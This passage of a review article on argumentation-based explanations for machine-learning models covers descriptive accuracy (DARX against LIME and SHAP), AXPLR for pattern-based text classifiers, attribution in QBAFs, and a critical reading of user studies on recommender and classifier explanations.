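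They propose making the graph more expressive by adding an argument for a combination of features, letting several arguments attack or support jointly, or splitting a feature into intervals with an argument for each. A separate argument for "blood pressure is medium" resolves the difficulty because making it false lowers the output, so it counts as a support. A joint argument for "misspelt and with pineapple" would fix the pizzeria explanation in the same way.

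Using intervals makes the graph larger, and the right intervals can be hard to find. A set of decision trees already contains the cut-off points, but the points where a large neural network's behaviour changes are not explicit. At the extreme, Potyka and colleagues note, many multilayer perceptrons (simple layered neural networks) correspond exactly to a graph of weighted arguments. Such a graph is correct and complete, but it may be no easier to understand than the network. In his 2024 overview, Rago pointed out that transformers, the networks behind large language models, had no such representation.

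### Descriptive accuracy

Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, ask whether other explanation methods are correct in a similar sense. Descriptive accuracy is the requirement that what an explanation says corresponds to how the explained system works. They define three versions for classifiers that output probabilities:

- *Naive* descriptive accuracy requires that changing any feature in the explanation, with the others fixed, can change the probability of the predicted class.
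- *Structural* descriptive accuracy requires every arrow in the explanation to be present in the classifier's own structure.
- *Dialectical* descriptive accuracy requires that replacing the present value of a positive reason with any other value would lower the probability of the result, and that replacing the value of a negative reason would raise it.

LIME and SHAP can violate all three. Both use inputs that differ from the real one in several features, so they may give a feature a non-zero number even if changing it alone has no effect. Albini and colleagues give a financial example with four inputs: a company's share price, a currency devaluation, the housing market and the news. SHAP gives the devaluation +0.03 towards the prediction of a "problematic external event", but the probability is 0.60 with or without the devaluation if the other three inputs stay the same.

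SHAP fails the structural requirement because it connects each input directly to the final result, whereas in this classifier the devaluation can affect the event only through an intermediate prediction about consumer confidence. Albini and colleagues therefore built versions of LIME and SHAP that follow the classifier's structure one step at a time. These satisfy the structural requirement but can still violate the other two.

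Their own method, DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanations), takes each arrow in the classifier's structure and tries every other value of the variable at the arrow's start. The arrow is a positive reason if all of these values lower the probability of the value at the arrow's end, and a negative reason if they all raise it. DARX drops all other arrows. The number of predictions it needs grows only in proportion to the total number of values the variables can take.

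The table gives the percentage of reasons that violated the requirements, averaged over 100 inputs. The last column is for the version of SHAP that follows the structure, and a dash means that this version is identical to ordinary SHAP.

| Dataset | SHAP, structural | SHAP, dialectical | LIME, dialectical | Stepwise SHAP, dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0% | 16.4% | 17.1% | – |
| German | 0% | 54.6% | 49.6% | – |
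| California | 0% | 16.8% | 16.8% | – |
| Insurance | 67.1% | 78.8% | 93.1% | 41.8% |
| Child | 71.0% | 75.4% | 91.2% | 21.2% |
| HELOC | 100% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 77.9% |
| LendingClub | 100% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

The structural figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because SHAP is not designed to describe intermediate steps and could only have scored 100% on the last two classifiers. The final column is stronger evidence, because SHAP has the right structure there and still gives many reasons that fail the dialectical test. Naive violations were rarer for SHAP, which had none on the first five datasets, 51.8% on HELOC and 16.2% on LendingClub. LIME's rates on the last four datasets were between 60% and 73%.

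DARX has no violations on any dataset because its definition repeats the requirement. Albini and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a "champion" for their own properties, meant to show that a method can satisfy them. A critic could object that they wrote the standard and then built a method to meet it. The percentages are still informative about LIME and SHAP if one accepts that a positive reason should behave as the standard requires. The support for accepting this comes from their experiment with human participants, not from the proofs.

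The percentages also don't measure what DARX leaves out. The blood pressure example shows that DARX misses the opposite of what the earlier mould misses.

| Blood pressure | Predicted class | Reinforcement mould | DARX |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | negative | support | not shown |
| medium | positive | not shown | positive reason |
| high | negative | attack | not shown |

DARX ignores the order of the values, so it handles the medium case correctly. Any other value would make the positive result less likely. For a patient with low blood pressure, however, moving to medium would change the result but moving to high would not. DARX drops the feature because not every alternative lowers the probability, even though blood pressure is again the only feature that matters.

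### Text and image classifiers

In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) present AXPLR, which takes base scores directly from the model it explains, whereas the reinforcement mould and DARX don't use them. The model is logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every pattern it finds in a text and converts the total into a probability.

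The example is a restaurant review: "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." It matches four patterns: a positive word ("better"), with a weight of 1.2; "hot sausages", 0.5; "nothing", −0.4; and "nothing" shortly before a positive word, −0.9. With a constant of −0.1, the total is 0.3, which gives a 57% probability that the review is positive. The model largely cancels the effect of "better" because it follows "nothing", yet "better" would appear as the main reason in a plain list of weights.

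AXPLR makes each matching pattern an argument. The size of the pattern's weight is the argument's base score, and the sign determines which class it favours. The constant becomes a default argument. A support links two related patterns if they favour the same class, and an attack links them if they favour different ones. An argument's strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers, and an argument with several targets divides its strength equally between them. This is a variant of a QBAF, because every argument also has a class and strengths can be negative or greater than 1.

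In the bottom-up arrangement, general patterns point to more specific ones. "Nothing" supports "nothing better" and "better" attacks it, so its strength is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1. The default argument, which favours the negative class, gets 0.1 from its base score and 0.1 from "nothing better", and loses 0.5 to "hot sausages", so its strength is −0.3. The minus sign means the model predicts the positive class. The explanation now gives "hot sausages" as the reason for the positive result, with "nothing better" as a weak reason against it.

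In the top-down arrangement, specific patterns point to general ones. "Nothing better" then divides its 0.9 between supporting "nothing" and attacking "better", leaving "better" with 0.75. The default argument still ends at −0.3, but the main reason is "better" again, ahead of "hot sausages" at 0.5. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that both arrangements always reproduce the model's prediction, so the proof does not show which explanation is right. They regard both as legitimate in different situations.

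Either way, the explanation reveals a mistake in the model. "Nothing better than" is high praise, but the model counts "nothing better" as negative and gets the right answer because of the mention of sausages.

Images have no ready-made patterns of this kind. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, explain a classification as a debate between two software agents, each arguing for a different class. The agents may interpret the same contribution differently. Kori and colleagues evaluate the debates by consensus (whether the agents end in agreement) and persuasion rate (whether one sways the other). They report good results on both, and explanations more faithful to the classifier than those of conventional methods. The separate comparison with the classifier matters more, because agreement between the agents is not itself evidence of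 faithfulness.

### Explaining the graph itself

Once a QBAF has dozens of arguments, their strengths need explaining too. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) adapted feature attribution to this problem in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. They use a derivative to measure how quickly one argument's strength changes as another's base score changes.

In the ventilation example, the building management system had a strength of 0.77 under DF-QuAD. The energy argument has an attribution of 0.47, and the point about elderly occupants has one of 0.03. Each of the three arguments against that point has an attribution of −0.03. This confirms that nearly all of the arguments' effect on the system's strength comes from the energy argument.

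An attribution explains one argument's strength, but people often want to know why one option beat another. Yin and colleagues address this kind of question in their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations. It needs its own answer, as a small example shows. Suppose options A and B both have a base score of 0.5. Argument p, with strength 0.8, supports both, and argument q, with strength 0.3, supports only A. Under DF-QuAD, A has a strength of 0.93 and B 0.90.

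For A, p has a larger attribution than q, 0.35 against 0.10. But p's attribution for B is 0.50, so strengthening p raises B's strength more than A's and narrows the gap. Subtracting B's attributions from A's gives 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 for p and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for q. So A is ahead of B because of q, even though p is the main reason why A is strong.

Someone who disagrees with the ranking would also want to know what could reverse it. In this example, A's lead is 0.5 × q × (1 − p), which is never negative, so no change to p or q can put B ahead. B would move ahead if A's base score fell below about 0.29 or if B's rose above 0.65.

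## What the user studies measured and found

Proofs about attacks and supports can't show whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. It might help in several ways, and researchers have to measure each one separately. A user might

- understand how the system works, which researchers can test with questions that have right answers;
- feel that they understand it, which only the user can report;
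- trust the system more;
- be more satisfied with it; or
- prefer one format to another, which does not show that either format is any good.

Albini and colleagues distinguish trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. More trust is not always an improvement, because a convincing explanation can lead users to trust an untrustworthy system.

### The film study

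Rago and colleagues tested their 2020 film recommender on 75 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person went through 70 films and rated the ones they had seen. The system then named up to three films it inferred they would like and three it inferred they would dislike. If someone disagreed with an inference, the researchers showed them two of the three explanation formats, one after the other.

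This happened with 51 people. Another 23 had rated too few films or agreed with the system, and one gave nonsensical answers. Of the 51, 17 saw the table before the text, and 15 saw the text first. Nine saw the text before the conversation, and ten saw the conversation first.

To test understanding, the researchers asked people how the system worked before and after their first explanation. The correct answer, one of nine options, was that it uses a person's ratings and those of similar users to infer which aspects of films that person likes. Three options were partly right, and the others included films with similar posters and "I don't know". Significantly more people chose the correct answer after the explanation (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large less than once in a thousand times). The three formats did about equally well. However, people did not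 report understanding the system any better (p > 0.547). Perhaps many of them had wrongly thought they already understood it.

The test was fairly easy, because people only had to recognise the right description. The table lists aspects and star ratings but not similar users, yet people who saw it did about as well as the others. Some may have picked the option that resembled what they had just read. Predicting how the recommendations would change after a new rating would be a harder test.

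Trust also rose (p = 0.017), by about a third of the standard deviation of people's individual changes. But people first rated their trust just after the system had made an inference they disagreed with, so that rating may have been unusually low. The explanations also let people correct the system, which could raise trust regardless of the explanations' content. The study cannot separate these causes because no group received an empty or unrelated explanation, or a chance to correct the system without an explanation. The lack of such comparison groups also weakens the result on understanding, since people may give a better answer just because they are answering the question a second time.

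Rago and colleagues write in their abstract that they "prove experimentally" that the explanations induce trust and provide transparency. In their conclusion, they more accurately call the findings "tentative". They also point out that Mechanical Turk workers have little at stake in a film recommendation and have a reason to finish quickly.

### Tables, text and conversation

The film study's satisfaction results cover only which of two explanation formats people preferred, so they do not show whether any explanation made people more satisfied than none. People slightly preferred the table to the text, and the text to the conversation. Few had no preference. About 90% gave the same answer when the researchers asked about trust instead.

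The table and the text differ in content as well as layout, since the table covers more aspects and the text goes further back in the reasoning. People who preferred the table may therefore have preferred its content or its layout. Some evidence suggested that people felt they understood more from the text than from the table, but Rago and colleagues warn that this may be a chance result of making many comparisons.

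The text and the conversation have the same content. In 18 of the 19 conversations, users interacted two or more times, so unwillingness to engage does not explain why people disliked the conversation. Their comments suggest that they wanted all the information at once.

In their 2021 journal article, Rago and colleagues report user studies in which they varied the characteristics of the explanations. Users generally preferred more information, but their tastes differed. The researchers take this as a reason to build a recommender that can adapt its explanations to each user. This is reasonable as a conclusion about preferences, but users may not understand the system better when they get the extra information they prefer.

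Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), at the University of Duisburg-Essen, studied similar questions with hotel recommendations in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*. They randomly assigned 170 Mechanical Turk workers to one of six versions of a recommender. The explanations summarised guests' reviews as text, a table or a bar chart, with high or low interactivity. Everyone could click to see why the system recommended a hotel, but only people in the high-interactivity groups could then ask about more features or read guests' comments on a particular feature. Each person chose a hotel for an imaginary holiday and rated the system on scales from 1 to 5.

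| Average rating | Low interactivity | High interactivity | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | 3.92 | 4.17 | yes (p = 0.002) |
| Effectiveness | 3.91 | 4.11 | yes (p = 0.047) |
| Trust | 3.86 | 4.05 | yes (p = 0.033) |
| Transparency | 4.02 | 4.08 | no |

The choice between text, table and chart had no significant overall effect. Only 48% of people in the high-interactivity groups used any of the extra options, so part of the benefit may have come from knowing the options were there.

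These results and those of the film study both fit a preference for more information with less effort, even though people in the film study leaned away from the most interactive format. The extra clicks in the hotel study led to extra information, whereas the film conversation gave people the same information as the text but took more work. All three film formats also let users object to a recommendation, so the film study did not compare an interactive explanation with a non-interactive one.

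Other differences may have contributed. Hotel users rated a single version, while film users chose between two they had just seen. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler paid a bonus to participants who gave a good account of why they had chosen a hotel, which gave them a reason to explore. Only 19 people in the film study saw the conversation. To isolate the effect of interactivity, a study would have to give all users the same information but let only some of them interact with it.

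Other work from Duisburg-Essen supports this reading. An earlier study by Hernandez-Bocanegra and co-workers found that people preferred explanations that gave percentages of other users' opinions to those that gave only a brief summary. Her dissertation, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, reports that interactive explanations can improve ratings of explanation quality, transparency and trust whether users click through menus or converse in natural language, so conversation is not a drawback in itself.

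In the 2021 hotel study, however, more interactivity made almost no difference to how well people felt they understood why the system recommended a hotel. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest letting users type their own questions and explaining why one hotel is better than another. Some of their participants asked for a way to compare hotels, a need that contrastive explanations of QBAFs address.

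Adapting explanations to individuals requires knowing which users want which explanations, and the evidence on this is inconsistent. Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018), in *Argumentation based explanations*, found that argumentative explanations improved perceived quality and satisfaction compared with baseline methods, but apparently only for people who decide intuitively. In the 2021 hotel study, people who decide more methodically gave higher ratings to every version. Yazdian Varjani, Kamal and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2026) still described it as unclear how visual and textual explanations suit different users, and studied the question with 54 people.

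### Plausible explanations and better decisions

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested AXPLR, their method for text classifiers, on two other measures: plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with human judgement, and whether the explanation helps people do a task.

To assess plausibility, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 500 clothing reviews and 500 text messages that the model had classified with at least 90% confidence. Mechanical Turk workers rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly each pattern or phrase indicated a positive review or a spam message. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni then correlated these ratings with the scores in the explanations.

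For clothing reviews, a plain list of the model's weights correlated with human judgement at 0.50 to 0.53, depending on whether people judged a pattern, sample phrases or the phrase in the review. AXPLR's top-level strengths correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 in the top-down arrangement and 0.60 to 0.63 in the bottom-up one. The base scores of the same top-level arguments correlated at only 0.42 to 0.49, so the improvement came from calculating strengths and not just from selecting certain patterns.

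The spam results are much harder to interpret. The workers' agreement with each other was close to chance, since words such as "call" and "win" can appear in any message. For patterns, AXPLR's top-down strengths had a correlation of 0.52, well above the plain list's 0.23 but below the base scores' 0.69. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reasonably give more weight to the clothing reviews, but the case for AXPLR's plausibility then rests mainly on one dataset.

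In the study, 100 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which is hard without training. They judged ten reviews, went through a tutorial with ten others, and then judged the original ten again, first without help and then with explanations. The explanations highlighted evidence for each answer but did not state the model's prediction. Each person saw one of four kinds: a list of words from a support vector machine (SVM, another simple classifier), a plain list of pattern weights, AXPLR's top-level arguments, or a version of AXPLR that people could expand to see further attackers and supporters. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of ten.

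| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After, without help | After, with explanations | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM word list | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Plain pattern weights | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, top level | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, expandable | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorial alone did not significantly improve performance. Access to explanations did, in all four groups, but the groups did not differ significantly from each other. With 25 people in each, two groups would have needed to differ by about one correct answer in ten to reach significance, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for AXPLR. No one given the expandable version mentioned finding the extra layers useful.

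It is also unclear what people gained from the explanations. One participant in the SVM group reported judging a review fake if it had "more red than green", which meant working out the model's prediction from the colours. Anyone who did this perfectly would have scored as well as the model, yet only 26 of the 100 people matched or beat it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that plausibility may not matter for this task, because people can use a pattern without knowing why it indicates a fake. They expect AXPLR to be more useful where people must decide whether to accept a model's advice, but this experiment did not test that.

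### What people take a plus sign to mean

Albini and colleagues' case against LIME and SHAP depends on whether a positive reason should behave as dialectical descriptive accuracy requires. To test whether this requirement matches human judgement, they recruited 72 people and kept the 40 who passed attention checks. The participants saw explanations from DARX, which always meets the requirement, for a classifier that recommends a control mode based on six conditions, such as wind strength.

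In each of six questions, participants saw a graph and the probability of the recommendation, and predicted what adding a positive or negative reason would do to that probability. Positive reasons were green arrows with a plus sign, and negative reasons were red arrows with a minus sign. Most answers matched the researchers' expectation that positive reasons would raise the probability and negative ones would lower it. Random answers would be very unlikely to produce this result (p well below 0.001). Participants who answered more consistently were more likely to agree with the researchers.

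This shows that people read the signs in the natural way, which matters because an explanation that breaks this expectation could mislead them. But it is weak evidence for DARX over SHAP. The colours and signs made the answer almost obvious, and no one saw a SHAP explanation for comparison. The question was also about *adding* a reason, whereas dialectical descriptive accuracy concerns *replacing* a feature's value. SHAP's numbers are averages of the effect of adding a feature, so a SHAP user could give the same answers.

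Albini and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a patient who learns that a high blood value contributed to a predicted disease, tries to lower it, and then finds that the change made no difference to the prediction. A test closer to this case would give people explanations from both methods, let them change an input, and record which explanation led them to expect the correct result.

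There appears to be no user study from 2025 or 2026 in which the Imperial group tests its explanations of recommenders or classifiers. The nearest is a forecasting study, *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025). It examined whether people's forecasts agree with their own views on the arguments, using a QBAF evaluated with DF-QuAD to represent those views. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a tennis player will win, and rejects the only argument for a win but accepts the only argument against. The rejected argument then counts as a second attacker. With every base score at 0.5, the two attackers reduce the strength of "the player will win" to 0.125. If 0.5 is the dividing line for both strengths and forecasts, an 85% forecast of a win would be incoherent.

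Removing incoherent forecasts improved accuracy, both for people in an in-person study and for language models. But in a separate crowdsourced experiment, people only partially followed the coherence principle, which Gorur and colleagues had considered intuitive. People might also only partially follow the principles behind the group's explanations, most of which no one has tested on users.
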